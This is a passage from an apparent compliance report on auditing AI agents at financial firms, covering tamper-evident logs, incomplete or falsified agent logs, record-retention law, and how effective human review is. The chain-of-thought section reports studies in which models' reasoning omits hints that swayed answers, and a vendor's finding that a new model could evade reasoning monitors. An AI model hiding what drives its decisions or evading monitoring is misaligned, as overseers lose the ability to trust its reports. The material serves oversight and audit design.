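After a discovery like this, somebody at the broker might want to alter the log. The broker can make alterations visible with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a record, and changing a single letter of the record gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the software computes each new hash from the previous hash and the new record:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), record i)

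As a toy example, let H multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new record and keep the last two digits. For the records 5, 8 and 3, starting from 0, the hashes are 5, 43 and 04. If someone later changes the second record from 8 to 9, its hash becomes 44 and the next one becomes 11, so neither matches the stored value. To hide the change, the forger has to replace that record's hash and every later one. It is easy to find a different record that gives the same hash with the toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with the functions real systems use, such as SHA-256.

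Someone who controls the whole log can still rewrite it and recompute the entire chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that such a rewrite can be detected only by checking the log against a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if a firm runs its own log, outsiders still have to trust the firm. The techniques for solving this are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked time-stamps to Haber and Stornetta, who published their method in 1991. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, later used related methods across the internet.

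A broker could send the day's final hash to its outside auditor every evening. If the log later produced a different hash for that evening, the auditor would know that somebody had changed the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish hashes on a blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events in batches of 100. They accept that storage nobody can rewrite is enough for internal audits, and that a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides of a dispute have agreed on one in advance. A regulated broker already has an auditor and a supervisor who could hold its hashes, so a blockchain probably adds little.

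Their system also combines the hashes in each batch in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash is left. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets a firm prove that a record belongs to a batch of 1,024 by disclosing that record and ten hashes. The firm could therefore give an ombudsman one client's record without revealing anyone else's.

### Missing and false entries

An unbroken chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. It cannot show that the entries were true when written, or that the software recorded everything that happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues expressly exclude completeness from their design goals.

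In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this limit with coding agents. They added a hash chain to aider, a program that runs an agent and writes its log, and then made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never generated. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the false entries were in place before the software computed the hashes. A separate ledger of the traffic between aider and the model exposed all 28 falsifications.

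Logs can also have gaps when no one intends to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used program, without modifying it, and it saved incomplete logs in 19 of 28 runs with one model. For example, when the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the program rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

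Checking a log against a second record is a much better way to find alterations than reading the log carefully. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each and gave readers both the altered and the original versions. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. On a different set of logs, a mechanical comparison with the outside ledger found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. These logs recorded short coding tasks, so a bank should not expect the same percentages, but its reviewers would face the same difficulty because a log with a missing entry can still look complete.

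Brokers have an advantage here because several of their systems already keep their own records. In the Novak case, the agent software wrote only three of the ten entries. Staff can compare these records with the agent's log and look for events that appear in one but not the other. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a firm's mail gateway recorded four external emails with attachments, but the agent's log recorded only three, even though the log's signatures and hash chain were valid.

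In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed an email, but the separate system that issues permissions held no approval for it. The confirmation proves only that someone using that account clicked a button in the agent's interface. Approval records are therefore more reliable if they come from a system the agent cannot write to and specify the exact action, including the recipient and any attachment.

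Zhao also recommends deciding how to test a claim before looking at the records. Suppose the broker says that a person approves every sanctions match it clears. The screening service lists 200 cleared matches for March, and the approval system holds 197 approvals. If the approval log is complete, the three remaining matches disprove the claim. If the broker lost an hour of that log when moving it to new storage, the three missing approvals may have been in that hour, and the correct finding is that nobody can tell whether the claim is true. Proving the claim is much harder, because the broker would need an approval for all 200 matches and evidence that the agent cannot clear a match without the screening service recording it. Zhao constructed these cases for teaching and has not tested the method on real records.

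### The model's written reasoning

The Novak log leaves out the model's chain of thought, the text that many models generate to work through a problem before they answer. There is good evidence that this text often omits what influenced the answer, so logging it might not show why the agent cleared the match.

Researchers usually test this with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

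The results depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. In *Lie to Me* (2026), another language model classified the reasoning as faithful in 69.7% of cases, while keyword rules combined with a locally run model classified it as faithful in 82.6%. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user.

A model's final explanation can omit even more than its reasoning does. In the same study, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. Two other models mentioned it in 97.8% of their reasoning texts but in only 3.0% and 5.3% of their answers. These figures come from keyword matching and are only a rough guide, but the gap is very large. A bank that keeps only the short explanation at the end of a file may lose the only record of what influenced the model.

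*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument has some force, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. An analyst might accurately describe how she compared two birth dates but leave out that a colleague had already told her they differed. But an investigator who needed to know about the colleague would not learn it from her explanation.

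Newer models may make this harder. The documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions.

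Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the agent's reasoning out of their log. They argue that its form varies between vendors and versions, it can expose private information, and a vendor's contract may forbid storing it. A firm could still keep the reasoning briefly to help engineers find faults, as long as nobody presents it to a client or regulator as the reason for a decision.

The log's other entries can show whether a decision was justified, whatever caused it. The agent proposed to clear the match because the birth dates conflicted, but entry 4 shows that one of the listed dates was the applicant's own. Reviewers should still check the decision itself, because Qwen's explanations in Huyut's test were often right when its decisions were wrong.

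A firm can test what influences an agent by changing one detail in a file and comparing the results. Suppose a rejected applicant suspects that her nationality counted against her. The firm runs her stored file 100 times unchanged and 100 times with only the nationality changed. If the agent refuses her 31 times in the first set and 4 times in the second, nationality clearly affects how it handles her file. The experiment cannot prove what caused the original refusal, but it is much better evidence than the model's own explanation. For simple decisions, such as refusing applicants under 18, the firm can use conventional software with a fixed rule instead, so that it knows the reason for each refusal.

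### Running the case again

This experiment needs many runs because a single rerun of a case shows very little. Screening lists and registers may have changed since the first run, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model. Even if the firm keeps everything it controls the same, the output can differ.

Language models usually pick each word partly at random. Setting the temperature parameter to 0 makes the model always pick the most probable word. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the output can still change with the number of other customers using the server. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰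 − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and the rest of the text then follows from that word.

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model at temperature 0 gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs. In the paper's own tests on financial tasks, two small models gave identical outputs every time at this setting, while GPT-OSS-120B was consistent in only 12.5% of 16 runs. The paper concludes that large models of this kind are unsuitable for regulated work. This goes too far, because record-keeping law requires firms to preserve what happened, which they can do without being able to generate the same text again. Two differently worded outputs can also contain the same decision.

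Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, compared decisions as well as tool calls. Agents reviewed 50 invented compliance alerts and chose to escalate, dismiss or investigate each one. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, made the same decision in all three runs on 41 of the alerts, but called its tools in the same order on only 22. In a separate task, it quarantined a faulty trade record in all three runs but called the tool that escalates the case to a person in only one, a difference that someone comparing only the final decisions would have missed. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, repeated both its decisions and its tool calls on all 50 compliance alerts, although that does not mean its decisions were correct.

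A rerun that disagrees with the log doesn't show that the log is false. Suppose an agent refuses a certain applicant 10% of the time, and the log correctly records a refusal. There is still a 73% chance (0.9³) that three reruns will all accept the applicant.

A rerun is more informative if the firm supplies the stored tool results instead of querying live systems. The firm also has to decide what happens if the agent makes a call that has no stored result, because inventing a reply would spoil the test. If the firm runs the model on its own servers, it can remove the effect of other users' requests on the model's output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does this. A firm that uses a vendor's shared service usually cannot, so it should ask how long the vendor will keep old versions of the model available.

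### How long firms must keep records

Financial firms had to keep detailed records long before they used AI agents. The table gives the main periods.

| Law | Records it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4, US brokers | Business communications and approvals of them | Three years, the first two in an easily accessible place |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, US brokers | Customers' account details and the information behind recommendations | Six years after the account closes or the information changes, whichever comes first |
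| SEC Rule 204-2, US advisers | Listed records, including written communications about advice and orders | Five years, the first two in the adviser's office |
| MiFID II and its companion regulation, EU | Orders and transactions; calls and messages about client orders | Five years; up to seven for calls and messages if the regulator asks |
| Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, from July 2027 | Customer due diligence | Five years after the relationship ends or the firm refuses the client |
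| Money Laundering Regulations 2017, UK | Customer due diligence | Five years after the relationship ends |
| Bank Secrecy Act rules, US banks and brokers | Identifying information | Five years after the account closes |
| AI Act, EU | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months |

If a client stays with a UK broker for 20 years, the broker must keep the evidence of her identity for 25, because the five-year retention period starts only when the relationship ends. That is far longer than any vendor is likely to keep today's models available. The FCA also requires firms to keep records of pension transfer advice indefinitely.

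The required format varies too. Rule 17a-4 once required brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since the SEC amended the rule in October 2022, a broker can instead use a system that allows changes if it keeps a time-stamped history of them and can recreate the original record. A hash chain satisfies neither option by itself, because it reveals an alteration but cannot restore the original. Rule 204-2 is less specific and requires advisers to protect electronic records from loss and alteration and to organise them so that they are easy to find.

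Under the detailed MiFID II rules, the regulator must be able to reconstruct each key stage in processing a transaction and see what a record contained before any correction. A firm whose agent places orders would struggle to meet this standard if it kept only the agent's final summary. The rules also require records of suitability assessments, so the firm needs to keep the client's answers as well as the plan.

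Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Under a special provision, financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so a bank can manage its credit-scoring agent's logs together with its other records. The provision does not specify whether the longer retention periods in financial services law then apply to every log entry, but a cautious bank would keep the entries that explain a credit decision for as long as it keeps the decision.

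These duties do not yet apply, and most onboarding and advice agents will fall outside them. As Zhao points out, Article 12 also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A firm that logged only what the Act requires might still be unable to show what its approvers saw.

### Whether prompts and tool calls are business records

US brokers also face uncertainty about what counts as a record. The message a client receives is clearly a business communication, and Rule 17a-4 covers "any approvals thereof" as well. But neither the SEC nor FINRA has said whether the prompts and outputs behind such a message count as records, according to *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026).

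*AI Prompts and Responses*, by Diamond and Sheridan, gives arguments for and against treating prompts as communications that a firm must keep. One argument against is that a prompt can be seen as a command to a machine, like a search query, while communication normally takes place between people. The rule is also limited to communications about the firm's "business as such", which might exclude a compliance officer's request for help drafting an internal policy. One argument for keeping prompts is that staff at an outside service may read the prompts sent to it. FINRA also already treats chatbot messages to investors as communications, and prompts can reveal how carefully a firm made a decision, which is evidence the record-keeping rules are meant to preserve.

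Most of this debate concerns employees who type questions into a chatbot. With an onboarding agent, software generates most of the prompts, which makes them look less like communications. But opening accounts is plainly part of a broker's business, so the argument that the prompts don't relate to its "business as such" is much weaker. A broker may also need some of this material for other reasons. For example, the result of an identity check is a due diligence record even if the tool call that produced it is not a communication.

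Law firms disagree about how much FINRA now expects. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) and a summary by Goodwin say FINRA encourages member firms to consider logging prompts and tracking model versions. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) says member firms should treat logs of intermediate tool calls as Rule 17a-4 records. This is sensible practice for an agent that acts alone, but it is the law firm's interpretation, and FINRA has adopted no such rule.

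Brokers have reason to be careful about record-keeping. In an earlier campaign over staff messages on unapproved apps, the SEC charged more than 100 firms and imposed $2.2 billion in fines, according to figures from the trade body SIFMA, reported by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The current commissioners seem less keen on such cases, and WatersTechnology's *Are recordkeeping rules ripe for updates?* reports that Rule 17a-4 is back on the SEC's agenda for 2026. Until the rule changes, the courts can still enforce it. In *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, a federal judge rejected the argument that the record-keeping rule is unconstitutionally vague (Choe and Patrone, 2026).

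For now, Saurack suggests that brokers treat AI interactions tied to customer information as records by default. In the Novak case, this default would cover nearly the whole log. Storing text is cheap, so the main drawback is the amount of personal information the broker would hold.

### Data minimisation and erasure

EU and UK data protection law limits firms to the personal data they need for a stated purpose and lets them keep it only as long as they need it. An agent's log can easily hold more than that, because the software includes each tool result in the model's input at every later step. If the log stores every input in full, the text of one bank statement may appear in it 20 times. The broker can store the document once and have each log entry refer to it by its hash.

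A client can also ask a firm to erase her data. The firm can refuse to erase records that the law requires it to keep or that it needs for a legal claim. These exceptions may not cover discarded drafts or the model's reasoning, so a firm that keeps everything in case it proves useful could have to find and delete them. When the anti-money-laundering retention period ends, EU and UK firms must normally delete the personal data even if nobody asks.

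Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the *aiAuthZ* design encrypts personal data and stores it separately from the data that the hashes cover. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted data and logs the deletion. The chain still passes verification, and the log still shows that the agent made a decision and what the outcome was.

The hashes that remain can still reveal some of the erased data. A century contains only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so anyone who has the hash of a birth date can quickly hash every possible date and see which one matches. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random value to each item before hashing it, and erasing that value along with the data.

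InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026) reports that some US advisory firms that used to delete client records after five years now want to keep them to get insights from AI. The SEC's minimum retention periods do not forbid this, but a larger archive does more damage if it leaks. Saurack notes that brokers and advisers must notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their personal data, including data held by a vendor. Firms often send agent logs to an outside monitoring service, which then holds the passport numbers and bank details in those logs.

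A firm can limit these problems by setting a separate deletion date for each type of record. It might delete the model's reasoning after 90 days, keep messages for the period its regulator requires, and keep records of identity checks for five years after the client leaves. If a client complains a month before the last of these dates, someone has to be able to suspend the deletion of her file before the software erases the evidence.

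## Making human review effective

In the Novak case, Ms Hale had the authority to refuse the application, but her screen hid the second birth date and she had the file open for only 85 seconds. An approval is a real check only if the reviewer can see what is wrong, has time to look for it and can stop the action before it takes effect. Data protection law and the EU's AI Act cover some of these conditions. Experiments suggest that reviewers miss errors even when a firm meets all of them, so a firm has to measure how well its own reviewers catch errors.

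### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person must then be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

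*Case C‑634/21* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, makes it much riskier for firms to rely on the word "solely" by having an employee click to confirm whatever the software recommends. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency's calculation of the score is itself an automated decision.

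The court was concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA could then avoid the rules by treating its score as mere preparation, while the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. A vendor whose agent sends risk ratings to banks is in a similar position if the banks' staff almost always follow them. The law is less certain when a bank runs its own agent, because the bank has the explanation itself. But the court looked at how far the score determined the outcome, so an employee's click gives a bank little protection if its staff hardly ever consider anything except the agent's output.

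European data protection authorities also say that a proper review requires a "thorough assessment" by someone with "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", in guidance quoted by the ICO (the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator).

### Meaningful involvement in UK law

UK law on automated decisions has differed from the GDPR since 5 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* finished replacing Article 22 with four new articles. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Firms no longer need one of the GDPR's three exceptions to automate most significant decisions. They must instead tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information.

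A UK firm can therefore either review its agent's refusals properly or automate them with these safeguards, but it must not present an automated refusal as a human decision.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, says a reviewer should have the discretion and authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take into account the data on which the decision rests. This review has to happen for every decision about a person, before the firm acts on it. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system does not count as human involvement either, since it happens long before anyone applies.

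The draft guidance treats a decision as a person's own if they set a simple rule in advance and software only applies it, such as a rule about which payment cards a shop accepts. On this reasoning, a fixed rule that refuses investment accounts to under-18s probably falls outside the provisions, but an agent's assessment that an applicant looks risky does not.

The ICO has already found reviews in hiring that failed the test. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the ICO examined thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but many of their managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager reads the applications that the tool marks green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. An analyst who studies low-risk applicants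 carefully and refuses high-risk ones at a glance would have the same problem, and the applicants she refuses are those who most need the review.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. It also said that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

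The 2026 guidance is still a draft. The ICO had planned to publish a final version in the summer, and a statutory code was not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In November, Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's separate guidance on AI agents is due in spring 2027 (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*). The ICO is unlikely to relax its view of after-the-fact review in the meantime, since it took the same view on advertising agents in November, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*.

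### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on human oversight cover only high-risk systems, such as an agent that scores applicants for an overdraft, and will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. People show automation bias when they accept a machine's output that their own check would have shown to be wrong.

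The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

| Law | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Power to change the decision | The relevant data | No minimum |
| UK Article 22A and the ICO's draft guidance | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | The data behind the decision, and training in the system's logic and limits | No minimum, but before the decision applies |
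| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to disregard, override or stop the system | The system's capacities and limits, and help to interpret its output | No minimum, but while the system is in use |

None of these laws specifies how long a review should take. A firm could argue that 12 seconds is enough for a simple file, and sometimes it would be right, but it would need evidence that its reviewers catch errors at that speed.

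Article 14 also requires two separate human checks, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. For a credit-scoring agent, the Act relies on a single reviewer being aware of automation bias, and that awareness may not help much.

### How often reviewers catch errors

Researchers measure automation bias by comparing people who see a wrong AI recommendation with people who judge the same case alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) made this comparison for debt claims that a creditor can win because the debtor never responded. Reviewers checked whether each claim met the legal requirements. AI assistance raised accuracy by about ten percentage points on the hardest check, which concerned the date of the last payment and whether the debt was too old to enforce. It added only one or two points on the check for a sworn declaration from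 the creditor, which unaided reviewers already got right 97% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, reviewers who saw its recommendation reached the right answer slightly less often than unaided reviewers did. The recommendations were clearly worth having overall, but this difference would still matter to a bank because the reviewer is there to catch the AI's errors.

Medical studies have found much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell less, but still dropped from 82% to 46%. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Diagnostic accuracy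 was 14 percentage points lower among doctors whose language model's advice sometimes included deliberate errors than among those whose model gave only correct advice.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested a task closer to financial compliance work. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had extracted from corporate reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured it, and these attitudes predicted performance better than age or education. Paying participants for accuracy had no consistent effect.

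On many approval screens, approving takes one click, but rejecting requires a written reason and a new case file. A firm can easily apply the finding about effort by making approval and rejection equally quick and having a different employee handle rejected cases.

Giving people time to research does not reliably help either. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants judged answers from an AI that they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They had the awareness that Article 14 asks for, but after searching the web they still became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. In the other experiment, showing arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, but none of the methods tested had an overall advantage. A firm could similarly have its agent list the best reasons against its own proposal, though the firm should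 test whether this also makes reviewers reject more good proposals.

#### The effect of explanations

Explanations can make automation bias worse. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people screened new ideas using an AI's recommendations, some with written explanations. The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, especially when it recommended rejection, so they wrongly rejected more ideas. An onboarding agent that writes a fluent explanation for each refusal could affect its reviewers in the same way.

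Explanations can help reviewers by revealing a fault in the AI. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real loans of $10,000. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Explanations that consist of checkable facts are probably safer than persuasive prose. A firm should also not pay its reviewers by the number of accounts they open.

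#### When reviewers improve the result

Reviewers can also make results worse by overriding an AI that was right. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use algorithms, describes one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and others in which judges often overrode the recommendations. Some judges outperformed the algorithm. A statistical model that included additional information predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately but the weaker judges' decisions less accurately, which suggests the better judges used information the algorithm lacked.

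Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment in lending and told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. Loan staff improved on it by correcting specific mistakes in a fairly small number of cases. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary is unlikely to catch such mistakes. Reviewers are more useful if they can read the original documents, telephone the applicant or see earlier notes from branch staff.

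A poor review can also do harm by giving customers false confidence. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) tested investment advice with customers of a large German savings bank. The customers followed the advice more closely when a human adviser had the final say than when it came from the AI alone, although they did not appear to think the adviser had improved it. This benefited them because the advice was good. But if an adviser approved bad advice without reading it, her involvement could make customers more likely to follow it.

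### What an approval rate shows

Some of the clearest data on how people approve an agent's requests come from programmers. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

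Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching and intervening, and many may be supervising sensibly. Programmers can usually run the code and see at once whether it works. But a compliance officer who wrongly clears a sanctions match may not find out for months, so she has much less chance to learn when the agent needs watching. Anthropic sells a feature that reduces the number of approvals, so it has an interest in showing that people find them tiresome.

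An attentive reviewer can have a high approval rate, because most requests may be sound. Suppose 2,000 actions include 40 errors. One officer rejects 24 actions, all of them errors, while another rejects 24 at random and catches 0.5 errors on average. Both approve 98.8% of the actions, and a perfect reviewer would approve 98%, so the approval rate is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches errors.

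The firm learns more about how carefully a reviewer works from the event log than from her approvals alone. The log can show how long she had each file open, whether she looked at the passport image and whether her rejections turned out to be correct. If she approves a file with 30 pages of documents in eight seconds, she has not read it. A longer time is weaker evidence that she has, since she may have left the file open while doing something else.

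### Reviewing everything or only the riskiest cases

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent takes 2,000 actions a day and gets 2% of them, or 40, wrong. If staff spend three minutes reviewing each action, they need 100 hours a day, the work of about 13 people. If they catch 60% of the errors, they find 24 of the 40.

The firm could instead have software rank the actions by risk and send only the riskiest 10% to staff. Suppose these 200 actions contain 28 of the 40 errors, and staff spend six minutes on each action, or 20 hours in total. If the extra time lets them catch 80% of the errors in this group, they find about 22, almost as many as before in a fifth of the time.

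Reviewers may also catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, because people tend to miss rare things they are searching for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In the banking example, errors make up 14% of the high-risk group and 2% of all actions, so reviewers of the high-risk group would have more reason to stay alert.

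Everything depends on the risk ranking:

| Errors among the 200 actions that staff review | Errors found at 80% | Errors missed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (the assumed ranking) | 22 | 18 |
| 20 | 16 | 24 |
| 10 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 (no better than chance) | 3 | 37 |

The ranking can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a country introduces a new driving licence, and the agent starts to misread it in 30 applications a day that the software ranks as low-risk. Total errors rise to 70 a day, but staff still find 22, because the number of errors in the high-risk group has not changed. A manager who tracks only the errors found would see no change.

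Staff could detect the problem by also reading a random sample of the other 1,800 actions. Reading 100 a day at six minutes each would add ten hours, bringing the total to only 30 hours a day. In a five-day week, they would normally find about three errors in the sample, but about nine after the new licence appears. The firm could then use the sample to correct its ranking.

Risk ranking conflicts with the law for some decisions. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the 90% of actions that nobody reviews have no meaningful human involvement, even if a random sample of actions is checked. This is not a problem for a reminder about a missing document, but a refusal is likely to be a significant decision, so a UK firm would have to add the safeguards for automated decisions or send every refusal to a person. From July 2027, EU firms will need human intervention in acceptances as well. A firm should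 therefore set aside the decisions that legally need a person and rank only the rest. If 60 of the 2,000 actions were refusals that the software had ranked as low-risk, reviewing them at six minutes each would take another six hours.

### Planted errors

The 60% and 80% catch rates are assumptions, and a firm can replace them with measurements by inserting cases it knows to be wrong. Airport security software similarly adds fake images of weapons to real X-rays of luggage. In onboarding, a planted case might contain a passport number that differs by one digit from the one on the form, or a sanctions match the agent has proposed to clear despite a shared birth date.

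If the firm plants ten cases a day among the 200 under review, it gets 200 results in a month of 20 working days. This takes about an hour a day. If staff catch 120 of the planted cases, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. Results for one person are far less certain. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 might have a true rate anywhere from 36% to 81%, so the firm should not discipline her based on one month's figures.

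Software must discard each planted case after the reviewer responds, so that a mistaken approval never opens an account, and the log must mark the case as a test. The planted errors must also resemble the agent's real ones. Staff who have practised only on misspelt names might not expect a clearance that contradicts the agent's own notes, as some of Qwen's did in Huyut's test. If the agent makes a new kind of mistake, the measured catch rate will be too high until someone plants examples of it.

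### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and make their mistakes independently, together they catch 96% (1 − 0.2²). In the example, they would find about 27 of the 28 errors in the high-risk group instead of 22, for another 20 hours of work. The second review could be worth paying for if the errors are expensive.

A second review may not be independent of the first. Suppose the first reviewer missed six errors because the evidence was not on her screen. A second reviewer with the same screen would miss them too, despite 20 extra hours of work. In the Novak case, correcting the screen would have cost far less than adding a second officer. A firm that does use two reviewers can make their judgments more independent by hiding the first decision from the second reviewer.

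### The reviewer's own answer first

A firm can also have the reviewer give her own answer before she sees the agent's. For a possible sanctions match, she sees the applicant's details next to the sanctions entry and records whether the birth dates conflict. The software shows her the agent's proposal only after she answers, and it sends any disagreement for closer review.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and similar ones on choices about healthy meals. The designs reduced people's reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a firm that chooses its approval screen by staff preference may end up with a less effective one.

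People can also hold on to a wrong first answer. *Man and machine* cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. If the agent is right more often than the reviewer, too little trust in it will also reduce accuracy. The method suits checks that a person can do reliably from documents, such as comparing dates, but is less suitable for estimating whether someone will repay a loan.

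### Limits on volume

At six minutes a case, someone who reviews for six hours a day can handle 60 cases, so the 200 high-risk actions need four people. If a new sanctions list doubles the number of cases overnight, the firm can let the queue grow, bring in more staff or let the four people work twice as fast. The last option looks easiest because nothing appears to go wrong, so the software should limit how many cases each reviewer handles and hold the rest. Some applicants will then wait until the next day, which the firm should count as a disadvantage of this approach.

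The ICO found that when there were many job applications, employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores. This tends to happen when there is no limit on reviewers' workload.

Some firms can reduce the volume of reviews by having staff review rules instead of cases. The Asian Banker describes a large bank whose agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and whose fraud team approves every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, though other changes may have contributed. This approach makes good use of staff time because each review covers a very large number of transactions. A bank could have its onboarding agent propose changes to the screening rules in the same way, and have conventional software apply those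 that staff approve.

### A second AI as monitor

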